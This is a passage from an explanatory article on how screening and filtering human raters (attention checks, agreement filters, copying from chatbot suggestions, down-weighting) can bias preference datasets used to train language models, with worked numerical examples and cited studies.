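The best evidence on copied judgements comes from an experiment that openly gave raters a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people on Prolific for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), and these participants produced more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main part of the experiment, participants labelled 200 quotes about the COVID-19 pandemic with themes such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

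One group worked without suggestions. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the page. In the group without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81–87% in the other groups, depending on the format.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the raters' majority labels. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 when the labels came from people who had worked alone and 0.79 when they came from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases. Llama 3.1, an open model, gained about as much when raters saw its suggestions.

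GPT-4's suggestions would also have changed what a reader learned from the conversations. Raters who saw them found 19 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while unassisted raters found four.

The usual screens would have shown little sign of this. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 for those who didn't, partly because they answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters failed 11.6% of the comprehension checks overall, with no significant difference between groups. Agreement among raters was also higher with suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five raters chose was 8% when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the page had already highlighted the labels.

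Some of the shift may have been an improvement, because a person choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. People who secretly consult a chatbot may also behave differently from people whose employer shows them suggestions. Still, GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better than either set matched unassisted people's labels (an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.47 and 0.44). Even raters who consult different chatbots could therefore push a dataset in the same direction.

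### Who fails the checks

Removing people can bias a dataset too, because those who fail a screen differ from those who pass. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, which used instructed items in an online survey, reports that inattention was more common among younger and less educated people. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention also varied with gender, device and experience of taking surveys. They warn that removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample, and recommend shorter questions instead.

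The people who fail checks may even be more typical than those who pass. In a 2016 study by Anduiza and Galais, summarised in SurveyEngine's *The science of attention checks*, people who failed an instructional manipulation check were younger, less educated and less interested in the topic than those who passed, which made them more like the general population. Evidence about language is harder to find, but people who read English as a second language are presumably more likely to miss a check hidden in a long English paragraph.

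The bias from removing flagged raters is often small. Suppose 30% of raters are under 35, and 60% of them prefer answer A, compared with 40% of older raters. Overall, 46% prefer A. If a screen removes 20% of the younger raters and 5% of the older ones, the overall share falls to 45.3%. A large error requires big differences in both removal rates and opinions. But even when the overall error is small, the screen can cause a serious loss of information about a group that started with only a few dozen raters.

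Projects that want their datasets to represent many groups often set quotas, and they can replace each person they remove with someone of the same age and gender. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes subsets of its data, totaling 2,215 raters, that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in five countries. Replacement restores the headcount, but the replacements have also passed the screen. If the screen removes impatient people, and impatient young people want shorter answers than patient ones do, the dataset will still underrepresent that preference.

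Leaving judgements copied from chatbots in such a dataset could do more damage. The same project asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose among answers that reflected different values. It then compared their choices with what 21 language models wrote by default. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. If chatbots judge answers by the values they express in their own answers, raters who copy them would hide the differences the project wants to record.

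In an experiment, the timing of a check also matters, because removing raters who fail a check given after the treatment can bias the comparison. Suppose a project randomly shows half of its raters long answers and the other half short ones, then gives everyone an attention check. Half of the raters in each group are patient and rate their satisfaction at 70 on average, while the hurried half average 50, regardless of answer length. All the patient raters pass the check. Hurried raters pass 90% of the time after short answers but only 50% of the time after long ones. With everyone included, both versions average 60. After the project removes the raters who failed, the short answers average 60.5 and the long ones 63.3. The screen creates this entire difference by removing more of the hurried raters who saw long answers.

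Putting the check before the random assignment avoids this problem, though an early check may make people work more carefully. Berinsky and colleagues warned in a 2014 study, cited by SurveyEngine, that excluding inattentive people can also make a treatment's effect look larger than it would be outside the experiment, where people are often inattentive too. Many chatbot users skim, so a developer may want to know what skimmers prefer.

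### Filters that remove disagreement

Screens based on agreement can exclude people for their opinions. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three such screens on two datasets whose creators had kept the answers of raters they considered spammers. One was the part of DICES from which Aroyo and colleagues had removed 19 of the 123 raters. The other was an opinion survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, with 40 spammers. The researchers considered 22 datasets, but most had not kept the spammers' answers or were no longer available.

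Each method gave every rater a reliability score, and the researchers removed gradually more of the lowest-scoring raters. At each step, they compared the average answers of the remaining raters with those of all the genuine raters. With every method, once about 5% of raters had been removed, further removals moved the averages away from those of the genuine raters. But 5% of the DICES raters is only about six people, so even a perfect filter would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers at that point.

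The filters did badly because most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, while honest people with unusual opinions got low scores. The few spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer randomly. In DICES, this may partly reflect how the dataset's creators identified spammers, since giving every conversation the same label was one of their reasons for removing someone.

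Removing dissenters makes a preference look stronger than it is. If 80 of 100 honest raters prefer A and a filter removes 10 of the other 20, A's share rises from 80% to 89%. The score gap rises from 1.39 to 2.08, which is a bigger distortion than when a fifth of raters copied a model that always picked A.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. A strict agreement filter could therefore remove a large share of the raters' judgments.

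Some widely used datasets are heavily filtered. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the researchers and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations. They removed raters they didn't trust or who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings for each answer. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of kappa, reached 0.706. With a similar rule, agreement rose to 0.843 in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), and the researchers concluded that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement.

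Keeping the most similar ratings raises agreement even if they are no better than the ratings removed. If five people each toss a coin, at least three must get the same result, so keeping the three most similar tosses always gives perfect agreement. The effect is less extreme on the HelpSteer scales, which have more than two options, but agreement after this kind of filtering is still poor evidence of quality.

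### Alternatives to exclusion

Whether removing flagged raters helps depends partly on how many raters judge each comparison. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer A, 20% of all raters click at random, and a screen removes all the clickers along with a quarter of the honest raters. With 100 raters per comparison, the screen reduces the typical error in A's share from 7.4 to 5.2 points. With ten, the error rises from 15.1 to 16.3 points, because only six raters remain and the added random variation outweighs the benefit of removing the two clickers.

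Li (2022) reached a similar conclusion by comparing survey answers about the 2018 American election with official voting records. People who failed attention checks reported less accurately whether and how they had voted. But the best way to handle their answers depended on a trade-off between bias and variance, which depended partly on how closely attention was related to voting.

*Down-weighting* keeps a doubtful rater's answers but counts them less. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate each rater's reliability from agreement with others. They gave reliable raters more influence over each pair's label, and gave pairs on which reliable raters disagreed less influence on training.

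They compared this with simple voting on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With DPO and a related training method, scores rose in 20 of 24 comparisons and fell in four, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 3.0. Gains were much larger with a third training method, SimPO, which had done very badly in some of the original runs.

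The benefit may not have come from identifying bad raters. The method also classed 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under simple voting. On one test, dropping the pairs that raters felt least sure about produced about half the gain. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers counted all the ratings in a given position as one person's. In MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores went mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a project that used such scores to dismiss raters would often dismiss newcomers.

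A project can also remove doubtful comparisons without removing any raters. Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained two reward models together, each on the pairs whose labels best matched the other's predictions. Average accuracy rose from 72.6% to 76.9% on the original data, and from 62.8% to 68.2% when the researchers had reversed 40% of the labels. However, this method can discard sincere minority opinions, which also differ from a model's predictions, and keep labels copied from a similar model.

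Changing the labels instead of removing them has the same problem. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that differed from a model's, 25% of one dataset and 20% of another, and language models trained on the changed data had higher win rates. The reversals may have corrected many mistakes, but they also replaced people's judgments with a model's, as happens when a rater copies a chatbot.

New human answers avoid this, provided the new raters don't use a chatbot either. Liu and colleagues mention collecting labels again with clearer guidelines or retrained raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or down-weighting answers only when the rater seems to have had no preference at all. If the rater had a weak preference that depended on the wording, they suggest improving the question instead. Replacing answers costs more than deleting them. But a few heavy users account for most of the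 observed ChatGPT use on Prolific, so a project that could identify them would need to replace the work of only a few people.

Whether or not a project removes flagged raters, it can report its results both ways, which matters most when rankings are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' comparisons, could change the top model. They searched for the most influential votes, and an ordinary screen would be very unlikely to remove exactly those. But a screen also removes far more votes and can change many individual verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues' filter reportedly flipped 18.6% of harm labels.

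### Does screening improve the trained model?

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with and without data from raters who failed a survey-style screen, such as an attention check or a speeding filter. Huang, Zong and colleagues came closest, but they tested reliability scores based on agreement rather than a survey-style screen. The experiments with reversed labels show what removing wrong answers could achieve if a project knew which ones were wrong, but a real screen also removes correct answers.

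Developers can't easily learn this from their finished models either. Liu and colleagues point out that companies train language models on a mixture of human and AI labels from many sources, so a model's performance doesn't show how good any one rater was.

Training separate reward models would be a better test. A developer could train one on all the data, one without the flagged raters, and one without an equal number of randomly chosen raters, to control for the smaller dataset, and then compare their predictions with new judgements from people working under supervision. Those people would have to include the kinds of rater that the screen tends to remove, or the test would favour the model trained without them. Developers also need to keep the flagged raters' answers, but the creators of most of the datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered had not kept them.
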